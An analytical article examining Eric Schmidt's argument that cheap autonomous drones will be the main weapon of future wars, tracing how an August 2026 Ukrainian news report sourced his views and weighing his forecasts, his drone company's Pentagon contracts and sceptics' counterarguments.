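# Eric Schmidt's argument that cheap autonomous drones will be the main weapon of future wars

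## What Schmidt said, and what was reported in August 2026

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, argues that armies should send machines into battle ahead of people, and that cheap drones in very large numbers should do much of the work that a few expensive weapons do now. He has made versions of this argument since 2024, citing the war in Ukraine as his main evidence, and has founded a company that builds such drones. In August 2026 the press circulated a blunter version, which appears in Glavcom's *Ексголова Google розкрив головну зброю майбутніх війн* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 15 August whose headline translates as "Former Google head reveals the main weapon of future wars". According to its subheading, Schmidt has bet on cheap autonomous drones instead of people at the front.

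Schmidt came to the subject through both government and business. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to *General AI* (2026), an article on Ukraine's military software by the investigative news site The Insider. He also co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Goldman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (2025) describes the think tank's 2025 fair, where drones flew over a crowd of technology executives and army officers. He runs the rocket maker Relativity Space, as he did when he spoke at the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025). His drone company is Perennial Autonomy, previously Swift Beat. Its best-known products are the Hornet, which dives into targets on the ground, and the Merops, which brings down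 other drones.

### Where the claim came from

Glavcom credited a single source for Schmidt's views, an interview in the American magazine Noema. In the interview, *AI & Drones*, Nathan Gardels asked him five questions, on the future battlefield, the decision to kill, damage to civilians, nuclear command and the lessons of the wars in Ukraine and with Iran. The interview was online by 21 June 2026, so the August news was at least seven weeks old. By 7 August Gardels had reused most of the answers in his own essay, *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, but he left out Schmidt's comparison between autonomous weapons and poison gas in the First World War. Glavcom's report includes that comparison, so the essay cannot have been its only source.

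Most of the Glavcom article, however, is not in the interview. Schmidt and Gardels never mention the American data company Palantir, the Hornet and its price, or Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to share what they know about the enemy. All of these are in The Insider's article, in the same order and often in nearly the same words. Both articles quote the same remark by Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, about "win-win" cooperation with Palantir, and the same praise of Delta from the US Army secretary. Both give the Hornet's price as $10,000 to $11,000. Schmidt told Gardels that Ukraine had brought "the largest revolution in military affairs in history", but both later articles call it one of the largest.

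A small error in Glavcom's article points the same way. Its opening lines have Schmidt declaring that data, artificial intelligence and swarms of cheap autonomous drones have replaced tanks and aircraft carriers as the symbols of military power. Schmidt didn't mention aircraft carriers or swarms to Gardels. The contrast with tanks and carriers appears in The Insider's introduction, just after a sentence about Schmidt, but as the journalists' own remark.

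Glavcom probably condensed The Insider's Russian article and credited only the interview behind it. The Insider published its English text on 27 August, twelve days after Glavcom's article, but the Russian version seems to be older. The English page links to it under the item number 295796. In its news feed, The Insider (2026) gave the number 295897 to a report on a court ruling of 10 August, and its numbers rose by about 35 a day between late August and late September. At that rate, the Russian article dates from about 7 August, a week before Glavcom's. This date is uncertain because an item may get its number when an editor opens a draft, some days before publication.

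Glavcom's sentence about machines going ahead of people and drawing the enemy's fire matches the Noema interview but nothing in The Insider's English text, so the writer may well have read both. Glavcom also added a remark by Fedorov that his ministry was working with Palantir, SpaceX and Schmidt's company on drones that would find and destroy targets with no person involved. The remark goes well beyond anything Schmidt told Gardels, but because it appears halfway down an article about Schmidt, readers could easily take it for his view.

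On 28 August, a day after the English version came out, Lin (2026) retold much of the material for readers in Taiwan in *AI革新烏克蘭戰場 科技巨頭助攻提升作戰效率*, with a general credit to foreign press reports. In Lin's version, Schmidt advocates large numbers of cheap autonomous platforms, with the Hornet as the example.

### The headline beside the interview

"Main weapon" is not Schmidt's phrase, and it fits poorly with the first thing he told Gardels. He said that war is now a contest of systems rather than platforms, by which he meant single machines such as a tank or a launcher, and that the right unit of analysis "isn't the drone or the missile or the launcher". In his account, the outcome depends on the whole arrangement of sensors, communications, software and weapons that lets an army see, strike and adapt faster than its enemy. That view gives him no obvious reason to single out one weapon. He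 does talk about drones more than any other arm, and he ends by asking for "cheaper, abundant systems", so an editor could infer that he ranks drones first, but he does not say so himself.

Glavcom's subheading changes Schmidt's meaning more when it puts drones at the front in place of people generally. Schmidt said that in future wars people will "go in last, not first", after robots have absorbed the enemy's fire and cleared the ground. He borrowed a line from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that it would be very stupid to let a human and not a robot be the first through the door, which assumes that people will follow. The people he did describe leaving the front were drone operators. He saw strong pressure to move them farther from the fighting and asked which systems would replace them on the battlefield.

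Gardels asked Schmidt whether machines would replace humans both in fighting and in decisions to kill. Schmidt answered "No" and said humans would keep the central role in life-and-death decisions. He then described a shift from controlling every shot to general oversight. Glavcom and The Insider reported only the shift.

It is fair to call the drones "cheap", since Schmidt used the word repeatedly. He never said "autonomous" in the interview, but he did describe a drone that has lost contact with its operator and "finishes the engagement on its own". The closest match to the subheading is a sentence in The Insider about "large networks of cheap autonomous platforms", but even there Schmidt expects only that they will play an increasingly important role.

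The headline is consistent with what Schmidt was saying two years earlier. In October 2024, at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia, he said that the US military should replace its "useless" tanks with AI-powered drones, and that a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, as the Kyiv Independent reported. He also used the word "autonomy" there, when he described how fast its cost was falling. *Quote of the day by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still repeating the line about the tank in July 2026. In December 2024 he told the American broadcaster PBS that the traditional way of deploying forces on a battlefield was "antiquated". He wanted people well to the rear and weapons in front, under what Benzinga's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Sees AI Drones As The Future Of Warfare* quotes as "meaningful human control". That month DroneXL (2024) summarized his position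 as putting machines rather than humans at the forefront of conflict.

The August headline summarizes Schmidt's 2024 position tolerably well, but Glavcom attributed it to an interview in which he was more careful. In September 2026 he wrote in the Washington Post that he had left Ukraine more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion, according to *Πρώην CEO της Google* (Golovan, 2026). The same week, LB.ua's *Перемогти Росію тепер означає більше ніж передавати зброю* (2026) reported his view that the way Ukraine fights does not match what is coming. He is therefore not simply presenting Ukraine's current drone war as the finished model.

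### Drones, jamming and the human in the loop

How much autonomy the word "autonomous" implies depends on the type of drone and the step of the attack. The most common small attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap machine that usually carries an explosive and is flown by a pilot who sees through its camera. Schmidt put the price of one at $500. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. Most FPV drones do too, but the term usually refers to larger, longer-range machines such as the Hornet or the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine in great numbers. Frontliner's *AI soldier* reports 472 Shaheds in the attack that ended on the morning of 1 June 2025. Interceptor drones, such as the Merops, are meant to bring down other drones in flight at a lower price than surface-to-air missiles.

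Nearly all of these machines depend on radio signals, and both armies use electronic warfare to jam or fake them. If the enemy jams the video feed or control channel of an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone is usually lost. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone on a long flight can no longer determine its position.

Engineers have responded by moving parts of the pilot's job into the drone. According to The Insider, the Hornet can work out its position from camera images of the terrain when it loses the satellite signal. Its camera locks on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away, and the drone then dives by itself, at which point most vehicle-mounted jammers are useless against it. Software that steers a drone over this last stretch to a target already chosen is called terminal guidance. The general reason for this work, according to Small Wars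 Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026), is that such systems keep functioning when their human operators are jammed or slow.

An autonomous drone carries out at least one step of an attack without a person steering it. The two articles behind the August claim differ on which steps the Hornet carries out after losing contact with its operator. Glavcom reports that it can dive on its target, which is terminal guidance, while The Insider reports that it selects a target and attacks it. The Insider's version gives the drone much more control, because it selects what to hit as well as how to get there.

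Soldiers and lawyers use two phrases for the human share of that decision. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike without that person's approval for each strike. A Hornet with a working radio link operates this way. Its software compares the camera image with reference pictures of military vehicles, ranks the possible targets and shows them to an operator, who only has to confirm. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon may strike without approval while that person watches and can stop it. According to Frontliner, humans in Ukraine still have the final say over strikes. Schmidt told Gardels that armies will move from having people in the loop towards having them on the loop, "supervising, auditing and intervening when something looks wrong". He compared this to how commanders have always delegated to subordinates. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants people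 always in the loop.

His first reason for expecting the move is jamming. He said that when the enemy cuts the link, a drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack alone, and that every serious military will choose the second. But a supervisor needs a link too, so if a Hornet has lost contact and is picking its own target, as The Insider describes, no human is in or on the loop.

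## Schmidt's case for sending machines first

Schmidt has made his case in pieces, across interviews, essays and newspaper columns. In its strongest form, it has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Cheap cameras, satellite positioning and guidance have ended the old choice between firing many weapons and firing accurate ones. (An observation, from Ukraine and the war with Iran.)
2. Where both armies have enough of these sensors and weapons, they can find and hit almost anything that moves near the front. (An observation about Ukraine, and a forecast for other wars.)
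3. A soldier who moves there risks death for very little ground, while an army can replace a lost machine cheaply. (An observation about Ukraine.)
4. Machines can do what the first soldiers in used to do: draw fire, expose hidden defenders, clear mines and push the enemy back far enough for people to follow. (A forecast.)
5. No weapon keeps its edge for long, because the enemy copies it or finds a counter within weeks or months. (An observation.)
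6. The side that builds and updates its systems fastest will win. (A forecast.)

Armies should therefore send machines in first and people last. They should also spend less on a few expensive weapons and more on large numbers of cheap ones that they can keep changing.

### Precision mass and the kill zone

"Precision mass", which other writers call "precise mass", is Schmidt's name for weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to use in very large numbers. He told Gardels that armies used to choose between a great deal of inaccurate artillery fire and a few expensive guided weapons. His example of precision mass is an FPV drone that flies through a single window, where massed artillery would have flattened the block. He said Iran also used precision mass when it sent waves of cheap one-way attack drones against defenders who had to answer with expensive missiles. He posed a hypothetical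 in which defences over the Strait of Hormuz stopped 97% of Iran's drones and missiles. Thirty in every thousand would still get through, and he thinks a hit on one tanker or oil terminal is enough to make insurance premiums jump and ships reroute.

Schmidt lists cheap GPS among the causes of precision mass, but in his May 2025 talk at the Milken Institute he said "there's no GPS" on the Ukrainian front because the Russians "block everything". Accuracy there comes from pilots and terminal guidance instead, and Schmidt partly concedes this when he credits the good results he has seen to "trained operators". Hitting a target with a cheap drone usually still takes a skilled person and a working radio link.

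He has more support for the claim that drones can hit whatever moves. Soldiers and analysts call the strip where this happens the kill zone. In the 2025 talk, he said that roughly 10 kilometres separated the two armies and that the danger reached well behind that gap. He also repeated a rule of thumb that anyone who sees a drone overhead will be dead in three minutes. The Belarusian news site Charter 97 summarized his February 2026 Financial Times column in *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine* (2026). In the column, he wrote that Russians who attack in small groups, on foot or on motorcycles, have about a one-in-three chance of being killed by a drone. In his September Washington Post article, he wrote that as much as 80% of Ukraine's losses occur while troops move between positions, and that some soldiers at the front stay underground for months.

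Machines also move, so the same sensors will find them. Schmidt claims only that an army can accept losing robots in the kill zone, not that they will survive there. In a July 2023 essay, *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine*, he cited an estimate that Ukraine was losing 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month, and he asked for 100,000 more.

Sending people in after the robots is harder, because the battlefield must first become safer for them. Schmidt's most detailed account of how this would happen is in his Financial Times column. Drones carrying air-to-air missiles first fight other drones for control of the air. The winner then advances with unmanned ground and sea vehicles, which can carry heavier loads. These vehicles take the first fire and extend the area that the winner's machines dominate before people go in. This sequence depends on one side winning the fight in the air,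 which neither Russia nor Ukraine had done when he wrote. By his own figure, Russia had taken less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and he expected the stalemate to outlast the war. "Humans last" is the least tested part of the argument, because Schmidt has not yet seen anyone carry out such an attack on a large scale.

### Platforms and systems

Schmidt's claim is broader than "buy drones" because he insists that war is now a contest of systems. At the Milken Institute he described one such system, which Ukrainians call the drone line. Large reconnaissance drones with very good cameras stay up for 12 hours and pass what they see to bomber drones, which attack. If the radio network between them fails, the bombers no longer receive directions to their targets.

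He admitted that he had missed this at first. He had advised building drones that use AI to find and hit a target, assuming that would be good enough. "It isn't," he told the audience. Targets move during a long flight, so a person has to redirect the drone. People also want to see what they are hitting, and Ukraine runs a points scheme that requires proof of each kill.

On Schmidt's account, if an army bought a million drones and changed nothing else, the enemy would soon learn to jam them. The army would also need sensors, tougher radios, programmers close to the fighting and factories that can change a design quickly. In 2023 Schmidt admired a brigade of 7,000 that ran on software built by ten programmers. In 2025 he said that the successful companies in Ukraine reprogram their products daily, while a typical new American weapon takes about 16 years from start to finish.

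Schmidt argued in an interview that if two opponents had a million drones each, no human could plan the battle without reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. He thought the outcome would be so unpredictable that both sides would be afraid to start, though he said this "may be naive". In the same interview, he said a Pentagon official had the opposite worry, that so much weaponry overhead would weaken deterrence.

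The broader claim is also harder to refute. If cheap drones perform poorly in a future war, Schmidt can reply that the army lacked the system around them. That system could include heavy weapons. Schmidt told Gardels that "every weapon will be supported by AI", which could apply to artillery and even to the tanks he wants the United States to give away. The case against any particular heavy weapon therefore needs separate evidence.

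### How the view developed

Schmidt first focused on communications. After a 36-hour visit to Ukraine in September 2022, he told reporters that the country had proved the value of information technology in war. *Ex-Google CEO says Ukraine proves value of IT in war* (The Star, 2022) gives satellite dishes and phone apps as examples. Bob Work, whose line about robots and doors Schmidt still quotes, briefed journalists with him that day, according to a transcript at George Washington University (2022).

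By the July 2023 essay, Schmidt was writing mainly about drones. He admitted he had been "completely wrong" about which kind would matter. He had first expected expensive models that could both watch and strike, then simple bombers, but the Ukrainians preferred FPV drones that cost around $400. He imagined swarms of these drones, with software that would work together to beat jamming. He already had machines going ahead of people in this essay, but only to get through one particular set of Russian minefields and trenches, where drones could "clear a path for the infantry". That October, he and Will Roper, a former head of acquisition for the US Air Force, wrote in TIME that war "now transforms at startup speeds" (Schmidt and Roper, 2023).

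Milley and Schmidt (2024), in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future*, predicted that ground robots would probably lead the first phase of "any war". Mark Milley had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023. Soldiers would follow after the machines had cleared the minefields and taken the first enemy fire. Much of the article, however, is about organization: shorter contracts, more business for start-ups, and small mobile units whose leaders can decide for themselves.

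Schmidt made his strongest claim in the 2025 talk at the Milken Institute. In future conflicts, he said, "the people are not going to be there", and they would drink coffee in their capitals while robots fought. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article he co-wrote, appeared three months later. It describes drones as "the most important weapon on the battlefield", which is close to the press headline of August 2026, but the sentence is about Ukraine since 2023 rather than all future wars. The article also says that two years earlier people had judged a Ukrainian brigade mostly by its Western tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, whereas a unit's power now depended on how many skilled drone operators it had and whether it could use drones in bulk. This account gives soldiers a different job, which fits poorly with the talk's prediction that people would be absent.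 In 2026, both in the Financial Times and with Gardels, Schmidt put people back in the plan, after the machines.

### From invention to output

For most of this time Schmidt treated quick invention as Ukraine's answer to a larger enemy. In September 2026 he wrote in the Washington Post that this advantage was shrinking fast. Ukraine had built interceptors that could destroy Shaheds, and Russia had responded with faster, jet-powered ones. Russia was also launching satellites to rival Starlink, the American network that Ukrainian drone units use. One commander told Schmidt his unit had stopped looking for targets because it lacked the drones to hit those it had already found. Schmidt wrote that a good drone can turn a war if there are hundreds of thousands of them, while a few hundred brilliant drones are interesting. Ukraine could not reach that scale alone, and he asked the West to treat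 Ukraine's arms industry as its own.

This changes the emphasis of his argument but does not refute it. In 2025 he had said that Russia adopts any Ukrainian innovation within six weeks. If so, the inventor's lead lasts at most six weeks, and after that the side with more factories has the advantage. He was already worried about Russia in January 2024, when he published *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War*, an essay with a subtitle about closing the "innovation gap" with Russia. The Financial Times column had already said that the ability to produce autonomous weapons in quantity would help decide future wars.

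Other observers agree with Schmidt that Russia has learned well. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Russia adapts quickly, using constant feedback from the battlefield. At another CSIS event, *Adapting Under Fire*, a speaker confirmed that Russia had a jet-powered Shahed much faster than the ordinary one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in April that each country was ahead in some areas.

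It is less clear whether Ukraine was losing its lead overall. In May, Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (2026) described Ukraine as adapting faster than Russia and the war as turning its way. A few days before Schmidt's article, Bielieskov (2026) took a middle position in *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, arguing that Ukraine had improved its odds, but not by enough to win. At the end of October, seven weeks after Schmidt's warning, GZERO Media's *Who has the upper hand in the Ukraine war?* (2026) featured Poland's foreign minister on Ukraine's battlefield gains. Those gains don't refute Schmidt's claim, which is about factories. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones per person of working age as Russia does, on less than half of Russia's military spending. It would be hard for Ukraine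 to do much more, which supports Schmidt's view that the extra volume has to come from abroad.

### His record as a forecaster

Many of Schmidt's predictions are too vague to check. Others only repeat someone else's target, such as Ukraine's goal of building ten million drones in 2025. The table lists the predictions that are specific enough to check, with their status in early December 2026.

| Made in | Forecast | Status |
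|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FPV drones that hop between frequencies can defeat Russian jamming | Failed as a lasting advantage |
| July 2023 | Sea drones and then armed land robots will follow | Came true |
| July 2023 | FPV drones will "eventually" attack in swarms | No date; still a forecast in February 2026 |
| September 2024 | Ground robots will probably lead the first phase of any war | No date; no sign of it in his account of the war with Iran |
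| May 2025 | Ukraine will automate its drone line during 2025 | Missed its date |
| May 2025 | Within a year, drones will be fighting drones | Came true early |
| May 2025 | The war will go on for a long time | Came true |
| February 2026 | Drone pilots will work farther from the front in 2026 | Probably coming true |
| February 2026 | Drones will carry air-to-air missiles | Came true for Russian Shaheds |
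| February 2026 | Russia will launch over 1,000 Shaheds a day in 2026 | Far off on the available count, with weeks left |
| September 2026 | The coming winter will be decisive | Not yet due |

Some of these verdicts rest on Schmidt's own later statements. In September 2026 he wrote that a change of frequency or a new jammer can make an excellent drone useless within months, which counts against his earlier view of jamming. Automation also ran late, since he still called it an urgent priority for Ukraine in February 2026. The evidence on land robots comes from Milley and Schmidt, who reported in 2024 that Russia had fielded ground vehicles able to launch anti-tank missiles and grenades.

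His forecast of drones fighting drones has better outside support. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security. The evidence that pilots are moving back from the front is more indirect. The Carnegie Endowment found both sides steering FPV drones from ever greater distances. Ukraine's restriction of Russia's use of Starlink in February 2026 revealed that Russian pilots had been flying drones by live video at ranges once typical of strategic weapons. This shows that pilots can work far from the front, but not how many have moved back from it.

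Schmidt said that Russia intended to reach 1,000 Shaheds a day. The speaker at CSIS counted a little over 5,000 a month, or about 170 a day, so Russia would have needed a sixfold increase. When Schmidt repeated the number to Gardels, he gave it as a production target, which is easier to reach than a daily rate of attack.

Schmidt has predicted the direction of the technology better than its timing. His view of who is ahead has shifted even more. He judged Ukraine to be losing the drone war in January 2024, roughly level in May 2025, "ready for the next phase of warfare" in February 2026, and in danger by September. Each judgement may have been fair at the time, since the advantage in this war does change hands, but none was a reliable guide to the following year.

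Two of his forecasts can't be judged yet. His forecast of a "drone wall" along the Russian border can't be tested until the war ends. He also expects the winter to be decisive, which he linked in his article to Russian strikes on power stations that Ukraine lacks the missile defences to stop. He didn't say what outcome would count as decisive, so this forecast may be hard to judge even in the spring.

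## Schmidt's drone companies and his financial interest

Schmidt has been predicting growth in a market where he sells drones. He set up a drone company in August 2023, a month after publishing an essay in which he asked for 100,000 more drones for Ukraine. Three years later, the Pentagon was buying attack drones and interceptors from the company.

### One company, several names

The company began as White Stork. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*, a repost of Forbes reporting, describes a "nesting doll" of limited liability companies in the United States and Ukraine that helped to hide its work and staff. White Stork was developing a drone for mass production that would use AI to recognize targets by sight. In February 2024, shortly after Forbes exposed the company, it became Project Eagle, according to UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is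 Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, also from Forbes. It took its present name, Perennial Autonomy, in 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*.

The Insider gives Perennial's previous name as Swift Beat, but the US Army gives it as Project Eagle, according to Janes. A NATO official was still discussing Project Eagle with Janes in November 2025, four months after Swift Beat had signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defence ministry. The two names therefore overlapped, and the company probably used Swift Beat for its Ukrainian business.

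Merops is the name of one of the linked companies as well as a product. Napatree Technologies, which also has ties to Schmidt, entered one of Perennial's drones in a Pentagon competition in early 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*.

### Merops and Hornet

Schmidt set out to build attack drones, but Ukrainian officials told him that the Shahed drones Russia was sending in waves were a more urgent problem. In response, he developed the Merops, a fixed-wing, propeller-driven interceptor about three feet long. A crew can carry its launching equipment on a truck, and software and a camera help it find, follow and destroy drones in flight. US forces have also used it against Iran's Shaheds, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). The US Army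 secretary put its price at about $15,000.

Schmidt returned to attack drones with the Hornet. According to TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date*, it carries 5 kilograms of explosive up to 200 kilometres on a one-way flight and costs $5,000, though other reports give about twice that price. Ukraine has used the Hornet against traffic on the "land corridor", the route through occupied territory from Russia to Crimea. Perennial also makes the Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone. In a press release quoted by Janes, a US Army officer said that soldiers could use it to follow enemy drones back to their launch point or destroy them in the air.

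How much the Merops has contributed to Ukraine's air defence is harder to establish. One claim is that Schmidt's company accounts for about 90% of the Shaheds brought down by drones. But sources outside the company told Resilience Media that the Merops hit 192 Shaheds in December 2025 and came second in a private ranking. If they are right and the ranking was by number of hits, the Merops made less than half of the hits that month, so the 90% figure cannot have been true then. It might describe an earlier period, when fewer firms were making interceptors, but it isn't reliable without a date and a named source for the count.

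The 192 hits are a much smaller share of all Shaheds shot down. Russia was launching a little over 5,000 a month, by the count given at CSIS, and Ukraine was intercepting 83% of them when Fedorov became defence minister, according to The Insider. On those figures, the hits make up less than 5% of interceptions, though this is a rough estimate because the three numbers do not all come from the same month. The Insider adds that Ukraine's interception rate rose to 91% within six months. That figure covers all of Ukraine's air defences, but it appears directly after a passage on the Merops, so a reader could easily credit it to Schmidt's company.

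### Sales to the Pentagon

Perennial and Napatree won at least four American orders or contracts in 2026.

| 2026 | Buyer | Product | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Pentagon's counter-drone task force | Bumblebee | $5.2 million |
| March | Drone Dominance, first round | Bumblebee, entered by Napatree | Part of an order for 22,320 drones from 11 firms |
| May | Pentagon's counter-drone task force | Merops, Bumblebee and Hornet | Up to $500 million over three years |
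| September | Drone Dominance, second round | Apparently the Bumblebee | 8,000 drones |

The May contract is by far the largest, but Dronelife (2026) describes it as an indefinite-quantity contract, so the Pentagon orders what it wants up to a limit of $500 million. The 8,000 drones from September would cost at most $44 million at the competition's price cap of $5,500 each. Most of Schmidt's potential American revenue therefore comes from a contract for stopping drones. His company stands to gain from the spread of cheap attack drones even if armies buy them from someone else.

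Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's programme for buying small one-way attack drones in bulk, began in December 2025 with a budget of $1.1 billion. According to Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’*, the plan was to deliver about 340,000 drones by the end of the final round in 2027 and to cut the price from $5,000 to perhaps $2,300 per drone. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that by September 2026 the stated goal was more than 200,000 drones.

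In each round, or "Gauntlet", military operators fly the competing drones and score them, and the firms that rank higher get larger orders. Owen West, who heads the Pentagon unit in charge of the programme, told the Senate that the number of winning firms would fall from 12 in the first round to between three and five in the last.

The first round took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February. Skycutter, a British firm with a Ukrainian partner, won with 99.3 points, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The operators had trained on the drones for only two hours. Napatree came third, but six of the 11 winners scored only between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

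The second round was harder. Of the 49 companies that tried to qualify, 19 succeeded, and each then had five weeks to build 120 of each design it entered. At Fort Carson, Colorado, operators with a week's training flew 1,858 sorties, in which they were supposed to face electronic warfare. All 11 designs in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 kilometres.

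Perennial won the "deep strike" category, and the Californian firm Neros won the close-quarters category. *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO won* (Amir, 2026) describes "a huge lead" for Perennial, while Harper listed only the order of finish. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros, which also came third in deep strike, received the larger order, for 14,000 drones. The result is weak evidence of the Hornet's performance, because Perennial apparently entered the Bumblebee and 15 kilometres is less than a tenth of the Hornet's range.

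### The ban on Chinese parts

West had told the Senate that the government expected to refuse drones with motors or batteries from China and certain other countries, starting with the second round. Most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts then failed to build a drone without Chinese parts and materials, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win*. The $300 million fits the second round, in which the Pentagon planned to buy 60,000 drones at around $5,000 each.

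Firms had already struggled with a looser version of the rule. By 25 August, more than five months after the first round's results, they had delivered only 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, and three of the 11 firms had completed their deliveries. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the delays to a shortage of permitted parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and chips. Ukraine and Russia make millions of FPV drones a year with cheap Chinese components that American firms may not use.

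This is a problem for Schmidt's argument that the United States should buy cheap drones in very large numbers, because he takes Ukraine's prices as evidence that it can. The Pentagon was paying about ten times the $500 he quotes for an FPV drone, and its suppliers still could not deliver on time. The American drones may be more capable, but Chinese parts clearly account for some of the price difference.

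Warheads are another possible bottleneck. According to an unconfirmed report in October 2026, an Army plant in Oklahoma would make them for Perennial's drones. The government owns and operates the Army's ammunition plant in that state, at McAlester, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Army under secretary tours McAlester Army Ammunitions Plant*. If the report is right, Perennial would depend on the government for warheads as well as orders.

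### Can a seller be a fair forecaster?

The obvious objection is that Schmidt is predicting demand for his own drones. The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* calls him a self-described "arms dealer" who uses the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for his systems. The article also quotes a US special forces veteran who, without naming Schmidt, called some of the Westerners seeking drone business in Ukraine "vultures".

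Schmidt's financial interest does not make his forecast wrong. His advice gives more specific grounds for suspicion than that interest alone, because it has changed much less than his view of the war. He wanted more drones, better software or faster production both when he thought Ukraine was losing and when he thought it was well prepared. That advice may have been right each time, but it would also have suited his company.

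Readers have not always been able to take Schmidt's financial interest into account. When he and Roper published their essay on drone warfare in TIME in October 2023, White Stork was two months old and Forbes had not yet revealed it. Roper has also worked with the company, though he may have joined after the essay was published. By August 2026 the connection was public, and Glavcom introduced Schmidt as the founder of Perennial. But its article on "the main weapon of future wars" had a picture of a Hornet at the top, so the forecast also served as an advertisement for the drone.

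Schmidt has backed his view with his own money, which is good evidence that he believes it. But investors often believe in things that fail, and having invested gives him a reason not to change his mind. The money also backs only part of his argument. Perennial's main products all fly, and an army could use all of them without moving any soldiers back from the front. Schmidt has made no comparable investment in the ground robots that he predicts will go in before people. His financial interest is therefore a weaker reason to distrust that forecast, and his investment is no evidence for it.

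He has also seen more of this war than most commentators. Project Eagle tested prototypes at the front with Ukraine's defence ministry, and Schmidt travelled there to watch drone warfare himself, according to DroneXL's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s Stealth Venture Accelerates Development* (2024). What he learned changed his mind on points that mattered to his business. Ukrainian officials persuaded him to turn to interceptors. He also admitted publicly that AI targeting was not enough by itself, although it was a main feature of the drone White Stork had set out to build. He probably would not have said this if he were only trying to sell drones.

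His access has limits, however. He hears mostly from officials and units that want drones, and they have little reason to show him where other weapons worked better. It is unclear how much combat data his company receives. According to The Insider, Fedorov said in March 2026 that the ministry was giving corporate partners access to real battlefield data. But Glavcom reports that Ukraine does not hand over raw data and uses it to train its own models.

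Schmidt's financial interest should matter least when the evidence comes from independent analysts. If they find that drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, the finding is no weaker because he repeats it. His interest should matter more for claims about his own products. After the second Gauntlet, Perennial said its drones had delivered "precise, autonomous engagement", but didn't say which steps of the attack they had carried out on their own. The Gauntlet ranking is better evidence, since military operators flew the drones and rivals had the same chance to win.

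Schmidt's advice on what to buy deserves the most caution. Firms like Perennial would be among the first to gain if the United States gave up its tanks and spent the money on drones, so the case for doing so should rest on evidence from people who would not gain. The Pentagon's orders don't provide that evidence. They show that a large buyer wants cheap drones, but the Gauntlets compared drones only with one another, not with artillery or tanks, and soldiers flew the drones.

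## The case that drones add to armies without replacing soldiers and heavy weapons

Few who disagree with Schmidt deny that drones matter. Justin Bronk, who studies airpower at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argued against relying on them in his August 2025 essay *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, but he also wrote there that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses in both soldiers and vehicles. Bronk and other sceptics think drones do their damage as part of an army that also has artillery, mines, aircraft and infantry. They expect drones to work less well if an army gives those up to buy more drones.

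### Earlier revolutions in war

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, made the historical argument in 2004, during a debate about an earlier "revolution in military affairs". He wrote, "Change, of course, is inevitable. But so is continuity," and he thought policy debates kept exaggerating the change.

Just before the First World War, Biddle writes, new guns began to fire faster, more accurately and in far greater volume. Soldiers who showed themselves on open ground died. Armies kept their infantry but changed how it fought. Soldiers learned to use cover, hide, spread out and move in small, independent groups while other units fired at the enemy to keep them from shooting back. Commanders held troops in reserve and arranged their positions in depth. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system" and argues that they sharply reduce the harm that even twenty-first-century weapons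 and sensors can do.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to drones in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They describe a second jump in firepower, this time in the air, from the 1960s onwards. Radar and guided missiles made it extremely dangerous to fly over a defended country, and Israel lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. Air forces responded with jamming, decoys, low flying and attacks on radar stations. Defenders learned to move their radars, switch them off and link them together. On this account, drones are one more kind of aircraft in a long contest in which aircraft and air defences try to find each other and avoid being found.

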